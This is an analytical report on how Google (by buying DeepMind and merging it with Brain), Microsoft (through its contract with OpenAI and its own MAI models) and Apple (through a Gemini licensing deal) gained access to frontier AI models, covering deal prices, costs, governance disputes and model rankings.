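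Outsiders could only guess why Google bought DeepMind. Re/code, the technology news site that broke the story, called the deal largely a purchase of talent and said that Google's chief executive, Larry Page, had led it himself (quoted in Payne, 2014, *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind*). Kopytoff (2014, *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race*) expected the purchase to help Google predict what its users wanted. Preimesberger counted DeepMind as Google's ninth robotics-related purchase in nine months. Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Gemini, did not yet exist.

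### How much Google paid

Google confirmed its purchase of DeepMind in January 2014 but would not give a price. Oreskovic and Roumeliotis (2014) note in *Google to buy artificial intelligence company DeepMind* that Re/code reported $400 million without giving a source. The news agency AFP, in *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014), cited reports of $400 million to $500 million. British newspapers reported £400 million, and most later accounts say $600 million or $650 million.

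The difference between pounds and dollars explains part of the confusion. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google Acquires London-based AI Company DeepMind for $500m* (2014) converts $500 million to £302 million. At that rate, £400 million is about $660 million, so it is probably the same price as the later figure of $650 million. The early figure of $400 million may be £400 million reported in the wrong currency, or it may leave out part of the payment. About $650 million is the best estimate, but Google has not confirmed it.

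The exact price matters little for judging the deal, because even $650 million was just over 1% of Google's $56.5 billion in cash. Two weeks earlier, Google had agreed to pay about five times as much for Nest, a maker of thermostats. Preimesberger put DeepMind's staff at 75, while Dean remembers 55 or 60. At $650 million, Google paid roughly $9 million to $12 million per employee, somewhat less than it had paid for each of the three people at DNNresearch.

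### What each lab produced

Google researchers, many of them at Brain, published the *transformer* in 2017. Most earlier neural networks for language read a text one word at a time. A transformer processes the words of a passage together, which suits chips that do many calculations at once, and calculates how much each word should affect the interpretation of the others. It became the basis of nearly all large language models.

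Brain and neighboring teams at Google then built a series of language models. BERT (2018) improved Google's search results. LaMDA (2021) could hold a conversation on almost any subject. PaLM (2022) had 540 billion *parameters*, or individual weights. Google had a capable chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but it had not made that chatbot generally available.

DeepMind specialized in *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Its Go program, AlphaGo, first learned from human games and then improved by playing against itself. One of its networks suggested promising moves and another estimated who was winning. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. The 2020 version was accurate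 enough to transform work on a problem that biologists had studied for 50 years, and it earned Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

Smith, writing for the technology news site Sifted, describes DeepMind as largely independent for most of this period, free to pursue open-ended research with its parent's money and hardware. But the labs also helped each other. Sutskever, then at Brain, co-authored the AlphaGo paper. AlphaGo ran on Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips designed for machine learning, when it played Lee. Google's *AI Timeline* lists new generations of these chips in 2017, 2018 and 2021. So neither AlphaGo nor AlphaFold is purely the work of the company Google bought.

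DeepMind also built language models, and it discovered something about training them that Brain had missed. In 2021 it trained Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion *tokens* (words and word fragments). The next year it used about the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had only 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla performed better. DeepMind's experiments suggested that a lab with a fixed amount of compute should use about 20 tokens per parameter. Brain's PaLM, published days later, had used only 1.4 tokens per parameter. PaLM 2, released in May 2023, was smaller than PaLM and performed better.

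### What DeepMind cost to run

DeepMind files annual accounts in Britain, which show how much more than the purchase price Google had to spend.

| Year | Revenue | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | £54 million | Loss of £282 million |
| 2018 | £103 million | Loss of £470 million |
| 2019 | £266 million | Loss of £477 million |
| 2020 | £826 million | Profit of £44 million |

DeepMind lost about £1.2 billion from 2017 to 2019, three times what Google probably paid for it. Salaries and other staff costs were its largest expense. Google had lent DeepMind much of the money, and in 2019 a company in the same group canceled £1.1 billion of these debts, including interest.

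DeepMind made a profit in 2020, but its revenue came from research for other companies owned by Alphabet, Google's parent, rather than from outside customers. Analytics India Magazine links the growth in revenue to inventions such as WaveNet, a system for generating natural speech, and to features for Android phones. These were valuable, but nobody outside Alphabet negotiated the price. Alphabet could have made DeepMind profitable several years earlier by paying it more, or kept it unprofitable by paying less. The accounts are therefore much better evidence of how much the lab spent than of how much it earned for its owner.

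A company thinking of buying a lab should therefore budget for much more than the purchase price. An independent DeepMind would have had to raise £1.2 billion from investors in three years, with no product comparable to ChatGPT. It might have raised some of the money, especially after AlphaGo, but probably not on terms that left its scientists as free to choose their research.

### The ethics board and the bid for independence

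Google never published the names of the ethics board's members. By later accounts, the board met in 2015 at SpaceX, the rocket company run by board member Elon Musk, and apparently did not meet again. Within months, Musk helped found OpenAI as a competitor. DeepMind also had an independent review panel for its health projects, which included an app for British hospitals. That panel ended after Google announced in 2018 that it would take over the health work.

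DeepMind's leaders then tried to secure their independence through a new legal structure. The Wall Street Journal's *Google AI Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Gain More Autonomy* reports that they negotiated with Google for years. Their proposals included a partial spinout, which would have made DeepMind a separate company again, and a legal form used by nonprofit groups, according to Singh (2021, *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*). The news site TechStory says they argued that the technology was too sensitive for the existing arrangement. Google ended the talks in April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work from then on.

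The talks probably failed because Google had little reason to agree. It already owned everything DeepMind had produced and employed everyone who worked there. It would have given up control of a lab on which it had spent well over £1 billion, and would presumably have had to keep paying for it. DeepMind's leaders could offer little in return except to stay. They had been in a much stronger position in January 2014, when they could still have sold to Facebook.

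The promise about military work did not last either. In February 2025, Google dropped the pledge in its published principles not to build AI for weapons. In April 2026, it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, according to Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, asked Google to reconsider. DeepMind staff in London began campaigning for a union, which Google declined to recognize voluntarily. A lab's independence did not guarantee a different outcome. OpenAI signed a similar contract, as did other incumbents and labs, while Anthropic refused to give up its restrictions.

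Nobody has published the full terms of the 2014 sale, so outsiders cannot tell whether Google broke any of them. They may have applied only to technology DeepMind had at the time, or only to AGI. That uncertainty is a weakness, because once Google had merged the labs, it would have been very hard to tell which parts of Gemini a promise about DeepMind's technology covered.

A safety condition in a sale needs someone who can enforce it after the deal closes. The buyer has no reason to enforce it against itself, and the sellers now work for the buyer. An outside foundation with a legal right to block certain uses might have worked better, as might a contract that returned control to the founders if Google disbanded the board. Google might have refused such terms. But the founders gave up their strongest means of enforcement, the freedom to sell to someone else, in exchange for a board that Google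 could let lapse.

### Why Google merged the labs

By 2022 Google was training very large language models in two places. Dean argued in a half-page memo that this was "silly" because it split the company's compute and kept its best ideas in teams that hardly collaborated. In the Gemini conversation, Noam Shazeer, an inventor of the transformer, says that one large team with all the compute is better than five small ones. Running many separate projects is a sensible way to look for ideas, but a frontier model is a single enormous project. Kavukcuoglu recalls that how a company organized its teams mattered less ten years earlier, because AI research was more academic then.

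ChatGPT made the matter urgent for Google, which declared an internal "code red" in late 2022 because it feared for its search business. Before then, AI companies had been fairly cautious about releasing new models. Hassabis was still recommending caution in Time's *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution*. Mallaby concludes that the reasons for a gradual approach disappeared once consumers took to ChatGPT. A few months later, Hassabis told him that it was "wartime" and that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn".

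Work on Gemini began in early 2023, according to Vinyals, and Google announced the merger in April. Hassabis became chief executive of the new unit, Google DeepMind. Dean became Google's chief scientist, and his first project, according to Pichai and Hassabis in *Google DeepMind*, was a series of powerful models able to handle text, images and other data. The name Gemini, Latin for "twins", refers to the two labs. The combined unit took its chief executive and name from the lab Google had bought, but a large part of the technology came from the in-house lab.

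Google took nine years after buying DeepMind to combine it with its own lab. The delay probably helped Google keep Hassabis, who ran DeepMind for more than twelve years after the sale, and AlphaFold might not have survived in a unit that had to improve search results. But keeping the labs separate also left Google with two language-model programs when it needed one. An owner that wants both independent research and a single combined project has to guess when to move from the first to the second, and the release of ChatGPT suggests that Google should have merged the labs a year or two earlier.

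### From the first Gemini to Gemini 4

Google released the first Gemini models in December 2023, eight months after the merger, and kept moving related work into the combined unit. In 2024 the Gemini app team joined Google DeepMind. Google's *The AI opportunity* explains that this was meant to get new models to users faster and improve them with feedback. In 2025 Kavukcuoglu became Google's chief AI architect, to get models into products sooner, and moved from London to California, Reuters reported.

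*Google releases highly anticipated Gemini 3* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Gemini 3, released in November 2025, beat OpenAI's best models on several important tests. Gemini 3 also took first place in Artificial Analysis' index, three points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.1, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Google Gemini 3 Is the Best Model Ever*. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, went straight to first place too. With Gemini 3, Google had caught up about two and a half years after the merger and nearly twelve years after buying DeepMind.

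The lead did not last. By August 2026 Google's best models were about 15 points behind the leaders on the index, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. Google had promised its next large model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, for June but never released it. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that Google had failed to prioritize coding. One of them said that in the summer of 2025 the company was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. If so, this is an example of the replacement effect inside a lab owned by an incumbent, since Google's existing business influenced which abilities its researchers worked on. The engineers spoke anonymously during a difficult period, although Google acknowledged that it needed to improve in coding.

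On August 5 Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the new role would let him concentrate on "the future of AGI" (9to5Google, 2026). Kavukcuoglu took over, but as a senior vice president under Pichai and without Hassabis' old title. Dean left the same day to start a company with three colleagues, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Jumper had gone to Anthropic in June, and Shazeer, whom Google had paid to bring back in 2024, had gone to OpenAI.

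Some DeepMind staff saw the change as another loss of independence and a shift of power from London to California. Google denied this and told Nolan that the lab would keep its separate leadership and research freedom. Both accounts may be partly right, since a lab can choose its own experiments while its parent decides which products they must serve. The person in charge of DeepMind now reports to Pichai from California.

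Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, at first only for a small group of cybersecurity partners. According to *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026), Google said that Argon beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on several tests, and it disputed a Bloomberg report that some employees were disappointed with the model. Argon and Astra tied on Artificial Analysis' index, which supported Google. Google extended access to everyone on October 13.

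The recovery came less than two months after the change of leadership, so the new structure can't explain much of it. Google had already said in the summer that it was training Gemini 4. Most of the work must have happened under Hassabis, in the same organization that had failed to release Gemini 3.5 Pro.

### Would Google have got there without DeepMind?

Patrick McGee calls DeepMind "the most consequential acquisition of the AI era" in a blurb on the Council on Foreign Relations' page for Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*. That may be true even if Google could have reached the frontier without DeepMind. The counterfactual test is to identify which parts of Gemini depended on the purchase.

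| Ingredient | Main origin | Did Google need DeepMind for it? |
|---|---|---|
| The transformer | Brain and other Google teams | No |
| Sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token | Brain | No |
| Distillation | Brain, with Hinton | No |
| TPU chips and software for training on thousands of them | Google's engineers and Brain | No |
| The balance between parameters and training data | DeepMind | Perhaps, for an earlier start |
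| Learning from human preferences | DeepMind and OpenAI, in a joint 2017 paper | Probably not, because they published it |
| Reinforcement learning for difficult problems | Many labs, with DeepMind prominent | Not for the basic method, perhaps for the experience |

The case for Brain is strong because it had the architecture, the chips, the training software and a 540-billion-parameter model before the merger. Dean points out that Brain's Pathways project had already aimed at a single large, sparse model that could handle many kinds of data, and that Gemini has all of these features. Three of the four Gemini leaders in the 2026 conversation, Dean, Shazeer and Vinyals, had also worked at Brain, although Vinyals later moved to DeepMind. The fourth, Kavukcuoglu, came to Google through the DeepMind purchase.

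In 2022, Google had a chatbot that it had not released, and its compute was divided between two labs. These problems held Brain back more than any missing invention did. Without DeepMind, Google would have had one language-model program from the beginning, so the purchase may have delayed its response to ChatGPT. But two separate programs sometimes find what one would miss. On its own, Brain might have kept building models that were too large for their training data, at least until another lab discovered the mistake.

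The best argument that Google needed DeepMind is that DeepMind had more experience with reinforcement learning than almost anyone, having rewarded programs for success since its Atari experiments. Since 2024, after the first Gemini, labs have used this method to improve their models greatly, letting them practice on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. DeepMind also gave the merged lab a leader whom researchers wanted to work for. An enlarged Brain could have hired some of DeepMind's staff, but probably not the whole team, and perhaps not in London.

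Yet OpenAI, which had never bought a lab like DeepMind, released the first widely used model of this kind, o1, in September 2024, before Google had one. Anthropic, in which Google holds a minority stake, reached first place within about five years of its founding. Both companies relied on the transformer and other work Google had published, and both hired people Google had trained. Brain had the same knowledge and much more compute of its own, so it very probably could have reached the frontier too.

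Google would therefore most likely have had a frontier model by the mid-2020s without DeepMind. It is much less certain whether the model would have come sooner or later. Dividing compute between the two labs might have delayed Google by a year, but DeepMind's experience with reinforcement learning might have made up for that. Google would probably not have had AlphaFold without DeepMind, because Brain was not working on anything comparable. But AlphaFold is a specialized scientific tool, so its success is weak evidence of how quickly Google could have built a general-purpose model.

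The purchase also changed which competitors Google faced. It kept DeepMind away from Facebook, which might otherwise have had one of the best AI research teams in the world from 2014. But Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because they feared Google would control AGI, and they recruited Sutskever from Brain to lead its research. If Google hadn't bought DeepMind, OpenAI might have started later or not at all, and a different company might have prompted Google's "code red" in 2022.

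## Microsoft: access to OpenAI's models by contract, then models of its own

Unlike Google, which owned both of its labs, Microsoft began paying an independent lab, OpenAI, in 2019 for the right to use its models. The contract put some of the world's best models into Microsoft's products, but until late 2025 it barred Microsoft from trying to build AGI itself.

### Why Microsoft looked outside

Microsoft already had plenty of good researchers. It founded its research division in 1991, and in 2015 four of its researchers in Beijing won the ImageNet contest. Their design, the *residual network*, made very deep neural networks much easier to train, and transformers use the same idea.

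In an email to chief executive Satya Nadella and co-founder Bill Gates on June 12, 2019, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, described what was missing. The email became public during the US government's antitrust case against Google. Engadget's *Microsoft’s OpenAI partnership was born from Google envy* links it to Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, $1 billion in July 2019.

In *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), Scott admits that he had dismissed OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain while they were competing to win games. He became worried when they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. Google had published the design of BERT, yet Microsoft needed about six months to train the large version, which had 340 million parameters. Google had finished its own at least six months before Microsoft started, so it had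 a year to put BERT into products and start on bigger models. Google had also just gained 10 percentage points on one of Microsoft's measures of how well search engines answer questions.

Scott thought Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning. Its search, vision and speech groups had very smart people, but their core deep learning teams were tiny and, even with more resources, would need time to learn to work at a larger scale. Nadella forwarded the email to the chief financial officer, Amy Hood, saying it explained why he wanted to "do this" and why he would then make sure the infrastructure staff delivered.

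The idea behind BERT was available to anyone, so Microsoft's main problem was engineering. A partnership with OpenAI could help by giving Microsoft access to the lab's models and giving its cloud division a customer that needed very large computers and could explain exactly what was wrong with them.

Microsoft may not have been as far behind as Scott feared. In February 2020 it announced Turing-NLG, a language model with 17 billion parameters, 50 times as many as BERT's large version and more than any other published language model at the time. Three months later OpenAI presented GPT-3, which was ten times as large and had been trained on Microsoft's machines. A model's quality depends on more than its size, but Turing-NLG suggests that Microsoft could have built large models by itself if it had kept spending on them.

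### What the contract included

Microsoft invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI starting in 2019, according to Fortune (2025). It began with $1 billion, made a smaller investment in 2021, and committed $10 billion in January 2023. Part of the investment was credit for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and OpenAI agreed to use Azure for its computing, so much of the money came back to Microsoft as cloud revenue.

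In return, Microsoft received a share of OpenAI's future profits, reportedly 75% until it had recovered its investment and 49% after that, up to a fixed total. It also received a license to OpenAI's technology, which let it run OpenAI's models on its own computers and build them into its search engine, its Office programs and its programming assistant, GitHub Copilot. In 2020, for example, other companies could pay to send requests to GPT-3, but only Microsoft could use the underlying model.

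The license did not cover AGI. OpenAI was controlled by a nonprofit whose stated purpose was to make AGI benefit everyone, and its founders did not want an investor to own the result. They defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board would decide when the lab had built one, and Microsoft would have no right to that system or anything after it. A second test, reportedly added in 2023, required a system able to earn investors about $100 billion in profits, and Microsoft had to agree that OpenAI had met it.

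Microsoft also agreed not to pursue AGI or train models above a certain size (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*). The size limit applied to training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token of data, so a company at its limit can double a model's parameters only by halving the data. Such a limit becomes stricter every year in practice, because competitors keep using more compute. Mustafa Suleyman, who joined Microsoft in 2024 to run its consumer AI business, called the limit "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's size.

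These terms were strange for a company trying to obtain AGI. Microsoft had paid for every model up to AGI, but it had no claim on AGI itself and had promised not to build it. The terms make more sense if Microsoft's executives in 2019 thought AGI was distant or unlikely and mainly wanted to catch up with Google in language models.

### The board crisis of November 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, but it had no board seat and heard about the decision only minutes before the public did.

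By Monday morning Nadella had announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would lead a new AI lab at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them. The board relented, and Altman returned five days after his dismissal, with a mostly new board. Microsoft got a nonvoting observer seat on the new board, which it gave up in July 2024 while competition authorities were examining the partnership.

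Microsoft's investment gave it no power to prevent the dismissal. It could influence what happened next because it had a license to the existing models, owned the computers they ran on, and could offer jobs to the people who made them. If most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, it would have had nearly everything a buyer of OpenAI would have wanted, without buying the company.

This depended on circumstances that Microsoft didn't control. The employees were loyal to Altman, who was on good terms with Nadella. If the board had dismissed him for a reason that the staff accepted, or if the staff had scattered among several companies, Microsoft would have been left with a license to models that would soon be out of date. Even a mass move to Microsoft would have interrupted research for months, and Microsoft would have had to compensate the employees for their shares in OpenAI.

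Four months later Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of the staff of his startup, Inflection. According to Fortune (2024), this was a sign that Microsoft was "determined not to keep all of its AI eggs in Altman's basket". Nadella had reportedly been in talks with Suleyman for months but told Altman about the hiring only the day before. According to The Information, by May 2024 Suleyman was overseeing MAI-1, Microsoft's first in-house model since its big investments in OpenAI that was meant to be large enough to compete with the best.

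### How the AGI clause became a threat

The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had little practical effect in 2019, when nobody expected OpenAI to invoke it soon. As the models improved, the clause gave OpenAI a way to pressure Microsoft. Fortune reports that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration of AGI. Windows Central reports claims that OpenAI planned to release a coding agent better than a highly skilled human programmer, call it AGI, and so free itself from Microsoft.

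Microsoft could have gone to court, where both sides could have argued over the vague definition. But a lawsuit would have been slow and uncertain, and Microsoft might have had no access to OpenAI's newer models in the meantime. It had no replacement ready because its own research was restricted. The two restrictions were worse together than alone because Microsoft, the company most exposed to a declaration of AGI, was barred from preparing for one.

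Microsoft had a threat of its own, because OpenAI needed its consent to become a more conventional company in which investors could hold ordinary shares. Some investors had made part of their funding conditional on this change, and Microsoft could delay it by refusing to sign. OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for much of its computing power, although it had begun to find other suppliers.

Each company could therefore have seriously harmed the other, but it would also have harmed itself. If OpenAI had declared AGI and few people had believed it, the declaration would have hurt OpenAI's reputation and probably led to years of litigation. If Microsoft had blocked the restructuring, it would have reduced the value of its own investment. The two companies reached a compromise in October 2025.

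### The new terms of 2025 and 2026

Under the agreement of October 28, 2025, OpenAI can still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts has to verify the declaration. Microsoft received about 27% of the restructured company, a stake then valued at roughly $135 billion. Its license to OpenAI's models and products now runs through 2032 and includes models made after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails" (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with others. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing.

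Six months later, on April 27, 2026, the companies changed the terms again. Amazon had said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI planned to use Amazon's chips. Directions on Microsoft (2026) says Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing the arrangement but did not sue. Under the new terms, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models. In exchange, it no longer has to pay OpenAI a share of the revenue from OpenAI products it resells on its cloud, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026).

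| Term | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether OpenAI has AGI | OpenAI | OpenAI, if an expert panel agrees | No longer affects payments |
| License to models and products | Excludes AGI | Through 2032, including models after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusive rights | Yes | Until AGI | No |
| Microsoft's own pursuit of AGI | Barred | Allowed, with compute limits if it uses OpenAI's technology | No change announced |
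| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until AGI | The same, spread over a longer period | The same share through 2030, up to a cap |
| OpenAI's choice of cloud | Microsoft has first refusal | More freedom, but model access for developers stays on Azure | Any provider, though products normally appear on Azure first |

Microsoft (2026) says OpenAI's payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reads this as the end of the AGI clause, as does Directions on Microsoft. Willison notes that as recently as February 27 the companies had said the definition of AGI and the process for recognizing it were unchanged. The payments are still 20% of revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, but the companies have not disclosed the cap.

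One part of the clause may still apply. The October agreement treats research, meaning the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models, separately from models and products. Microsoft's rights to research last only until 2030, or until the panel verifies AGI if that comes first, and the April announcement doesn't mention these rights. Microsoft keeps its rights to weights, model architecture and the code for running and adjusting models, so it could keep using a model it already has, but it would need its own methods to make the next one.

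The definition of research also covers models that OpenAI makes only for internal use. A lab that reached AGI might well keep its best model to itself for some time, to speed up its own research or because releasing it seemed dangerous. If the panel had verified AGI, or 2030 had passed, Microsoft might have no right to that model, even though its license includes models made after AGI. The "safety guardrails" could limit the license further, since the companies have not said publicly what they are or who decides whether they are sufficient.

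### Microsoft's own models

In August 2025, before the restrictions ended, Suleyman's division introduced MAI-1-preview, the first foundation model it had trained entirely by itself. Microsoft used roughly 15,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train it, while xAI had used more than 100,000 for its model Grok, according to Semafor's *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models*. Suleyman said MAI-1-preview was "punching way above its weight". By September the model ranked 24th among text models, according to *Microsoft to spend heavily to build its own AI chip cluster*, and Suleyman told employees that Microsoft would invest heavily in more chips.

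On November 6, 2025, nine days after signing the new agreement, Microsoft announced a "superintelligence" team under Suleyman. The team's chief scientist, Karén Simonyan, had come from Inflection, and Microsoft had hired others from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn that the company would need several years to be fully on a path to the frontier. In August 2026 the team's leader was Ali Farhadi, who told Foley (2026), for *Microsoft 2.5*, that its long-term mission was self-sufficiency. Microsoft was using the contract, ordinary recruitment and the Inflection deal together, so nobody can credit its later models to just one of them.

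The first results were three specialized models, for transcription, speech and images, which Microsoft offered in April 2026. In the same week Suleyman told Albergotti (2026), in *Microsoft doesn’t mind following the leader on AI*, that there was "an enormous advantage in being just behind the frontier", because Microsoft could use preview versions of the best models in its products and to develop its own models. Albergotti suspected that Suleyman would rather be in the lead, but agreed that many customers would accept a slightly weaker model if it cost less to run.

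Seven more models followed in June. The most important was MAI-Thinking-1, a medium-sized reasoning model with a trillion parameters, of which it uses 35 billion for each token. *Building a hill-climbing machine* (Suleyman, 2026) reports that people preferred its answers to those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-range Anthropic model, in blind comparisons. Another of the seven, a small coding model, was comparable to Anthropic's cheapest line, Haiku. Suleyman told Semafor that Microsoft had matched the best models of a few months earlier in only six months. But in the long run, he said in an interview quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft AI CEO*, Microsoft had to be able to train models "at the absolute frontier".

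Artificial Analysis' index put Microsoft further back, since it was missing from July's leading group of six labs.

On October 15 Microsoft announced MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 80 billion of them for each token. Suleyman told employees that it was better than the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and took a quarter of the compute to train, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider story. He also said it needed a twelfth as much compute as a similar model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek.

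This is the best evidence so far that Microsoft can train a frontier model. But a *base model* has only been through the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text and other data. A lab then has to teach it to follow instructions, reason through long problems and use software tools, and much of the recent progress has come from that later stage. GPT-5.6 Sol was also no longer OpenAI's best model, since GPT-6 Astra, released in September, had scored six points higher on the same version of Artificial Analysis' index. In November Microsoft was still offering MAI-Thinking-1 as its general reasoning model, so it had not yet turned its better base model into a general-purpose product.

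In November, Microsoft released another seven models, with an emphasis on price. According to Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026), the coding model MAI Code 2 reached 98% of the quality of GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price, and 96% of the quality of Claude Opus 5.5 at 5% of the price. *微软编程 AI 模型* (吴, 2026) gives the average cost per task as $0.31 for Microsoft's model, $0.76 for OpenAI's and $6.31 for Anthropic's.

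TrustList's *MAI Code 2* (2026) notes that Microsoft calculated the model's cost at a 50% promotional discount. Without the discount, a task would cost about $0.62, which is roughly four-fifths as much as with GPT-6.1 Sol and still about 90% less than with Opus 5.5. Microsoft has not yet tuned the model for fundamental science or very long autonomous tasks, two of the abilities most relevant to AGI. By then OpenAI and Anthropic also had stronger models than the two in the comparison.

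These results suggest that Microsoft is a few months behind in the first stage of training and probably further behind in finished general-purpose models. That is rapid progress for a team formed in November 2025. This pace suggests that Microsoft's earlier weakness was partly due to the contract and to how little compute it gave its own researchers.

### How much the contract helped Microsoft's own lab

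Suleyman writes that Microsoft built every component of its models itself and does not use distillation from other labs' models. Albergotti nevertheless thinks that access to OpenAI's unreleased work helps Microsoft's researchers take shortcuts. Both can be true, because researchers who know exactly how good a competitor's base model is, and how much compute it took, can judge whether their own methods are working even if they copy nothing. Suleyman's comparison of MAI-Base-2 with GPT-5.6 relied on confidential technical information about OpenAI's models, which a lab without such a contract could not have had.

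Microsoft also has a legal reason to keep its models free of OpenAI's technology. The compute limits in the October agreement apply only if Microsoft uses that technology to develop AGI. OpenAI says the limits are much higher than the compute used for the leading models of 2025, but Microsoft might still reach them in the next several years. Anything Microsoft built on OpenAI's technology could also become a problem when the license expires in 2032.

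The right to another lab's methods does not guarantee that a company can use them. Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's research when it trained MAI-1-preview, yet the model ranked 24th. A shortage of chips and the limit on training compute explain some of that result, and a lack of absorptive capacity probably explains the rest. Scott had warned in 2019 that Microsoft's small teams would need practice before they could train large models, but they got little practice at the largest scale over the next five years because OpenAI was training those models.

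Microsoft's investment gives it another reason to hold back from competing with OpenAI. Suppose a customer moves $100 of spending from OpenAI to one of Microsoft's own models. Until OpenAI's payments reach their cap, Microsoft loses $20 of revenue share, and its stake in OpenAI becomes slightly less valuable. Microsoft still gains, because it receives the other $80 before costs, but a competitor with no stake would gain more, which is a mild replacement effect. 凤凰网 makes the related point, about Suleyman's remarks to employees, that any criticism of OpenAI could reduce the value of Microsoft's investment, which may be worth more than $100 billion.

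### Apple and Gemini

Apple came to depend on another company's models much later, and on simpler terms. In 2024 it promised a version of its assistant, Siri, that could use personal information and operate apps. In March 2025 Apple postponed the new Siri because it did not work reliably enough. Apple had bought more AI companies than any other company in CSET's count, yet its own language models were well behind the leaders.

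In January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base the next generation of Apple's models on Gemini. Apple said it chose Google's technology after a careful evaluation. Apple reportedly pays about $1 billion a year for it, compared with the more than $30 billion a year it spends on research and development. Apple planned to run the models on its own devices and servers so that Google would not see its customers' data, and it kept a separate arrangement that lets Siri pass questions to ChatGPT.

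Apple got no stake in Google's lab and accepted no known limit on its own research. If Apple only wants a good assistant on its phones, the deal may be a better bargain than spending tens of billions of dollars on data centers. Apple can also change suppliers, which is easier now that several labs have models of similar quality.

Apple's choice of supplier was tested early, when Google fell well behind OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026. Google recovered with Gemini 4, but Apple could do nothing to speed up the recovery. The slump probably mattered little for Siri, because Google was weakest in coding and few people use Siri to write software, but a company that wanted AGI would have had more reason to worry.

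### What access by contract gives and withholds

The contract first of all saved Microsoft time. It could sell products based on GPT-4 in early 2023, while Google was still deciding how to combine its two labs. If Microsoft had relied on its own researchers, it might have had a comparable model a year or two later, judging by how quickly it produced Turing-NLG and, once Microsoft was free to try, MAI-Base-2. The contract was also a very good investment. A little over $13 billion became a stake worth about ten times as much on paper, and Microsoft also earned revenue from OpenAI's cloud spending.

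The early access did not give Microsoft a lasting lead in products. Semafor observes that Copilot came first, but that other companies then made the most successful AI products, such as ChatGPT for consumers and Claude for programmers. Some Microsoft employees were using Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, until Microsoft cut off access in several divisions in 2026, partly to save money and partly to make them use and improve Copilot. OpenAI could always sell to the same customers as Microsoft, and it knew its own models better.

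Microsoft was late to start building its own lab because it depended on OpenAI. In Gans and Stern's model, an incumbent that can buy inventions cheaply does less research of its own. Microsoft went further and promised not to do the research that mattered most. If OpenAI had reached AGI in 2024, Microsoft would have had no right to use it and no comparable lab of its own.

The revised terms are much better for a company that wants AGI. Microsoft can use OpenAI's models through 2032 and profit from OpenAI's growth while competing with it. Microsoft could negotiate these terms only because it already had things OpenAI needed, above all data centers and the power to block a restructuring. A company that approached a leading lab today with only money to offer would probably get something closer to Apple's contract, which provides good models for as long as the supplier makes them but lets the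 supplier decide what it develops next.

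## License-and-hire deals: Inflection, Adept, Character.AI and Windsurf

Between March 2024 and July 2025, Microsoft, Amazon and Google hired the leaders of four AI startups and paid each startup for a license to its technology, without buying any of the startups. These deals gave them people who make models, whereas a contract like Microsoft's with OpenAI provides only the models. Three of the startups, Inflection, Adept and Character.AI, had been training large models of their own, and after the deals they stopped trying to match the best models.

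### What the buyer pays for

A license-and-hire deal usually leaves the startup's ownership unchanged, although a buyer sometimes takes a minority stake, as Meta did with the data company Scale AI. Hutchinson stresses how much time companies save by avoiding a full acquisition, since they don't have to negotiate a merger agreement or wait for regulators between signing and closing.

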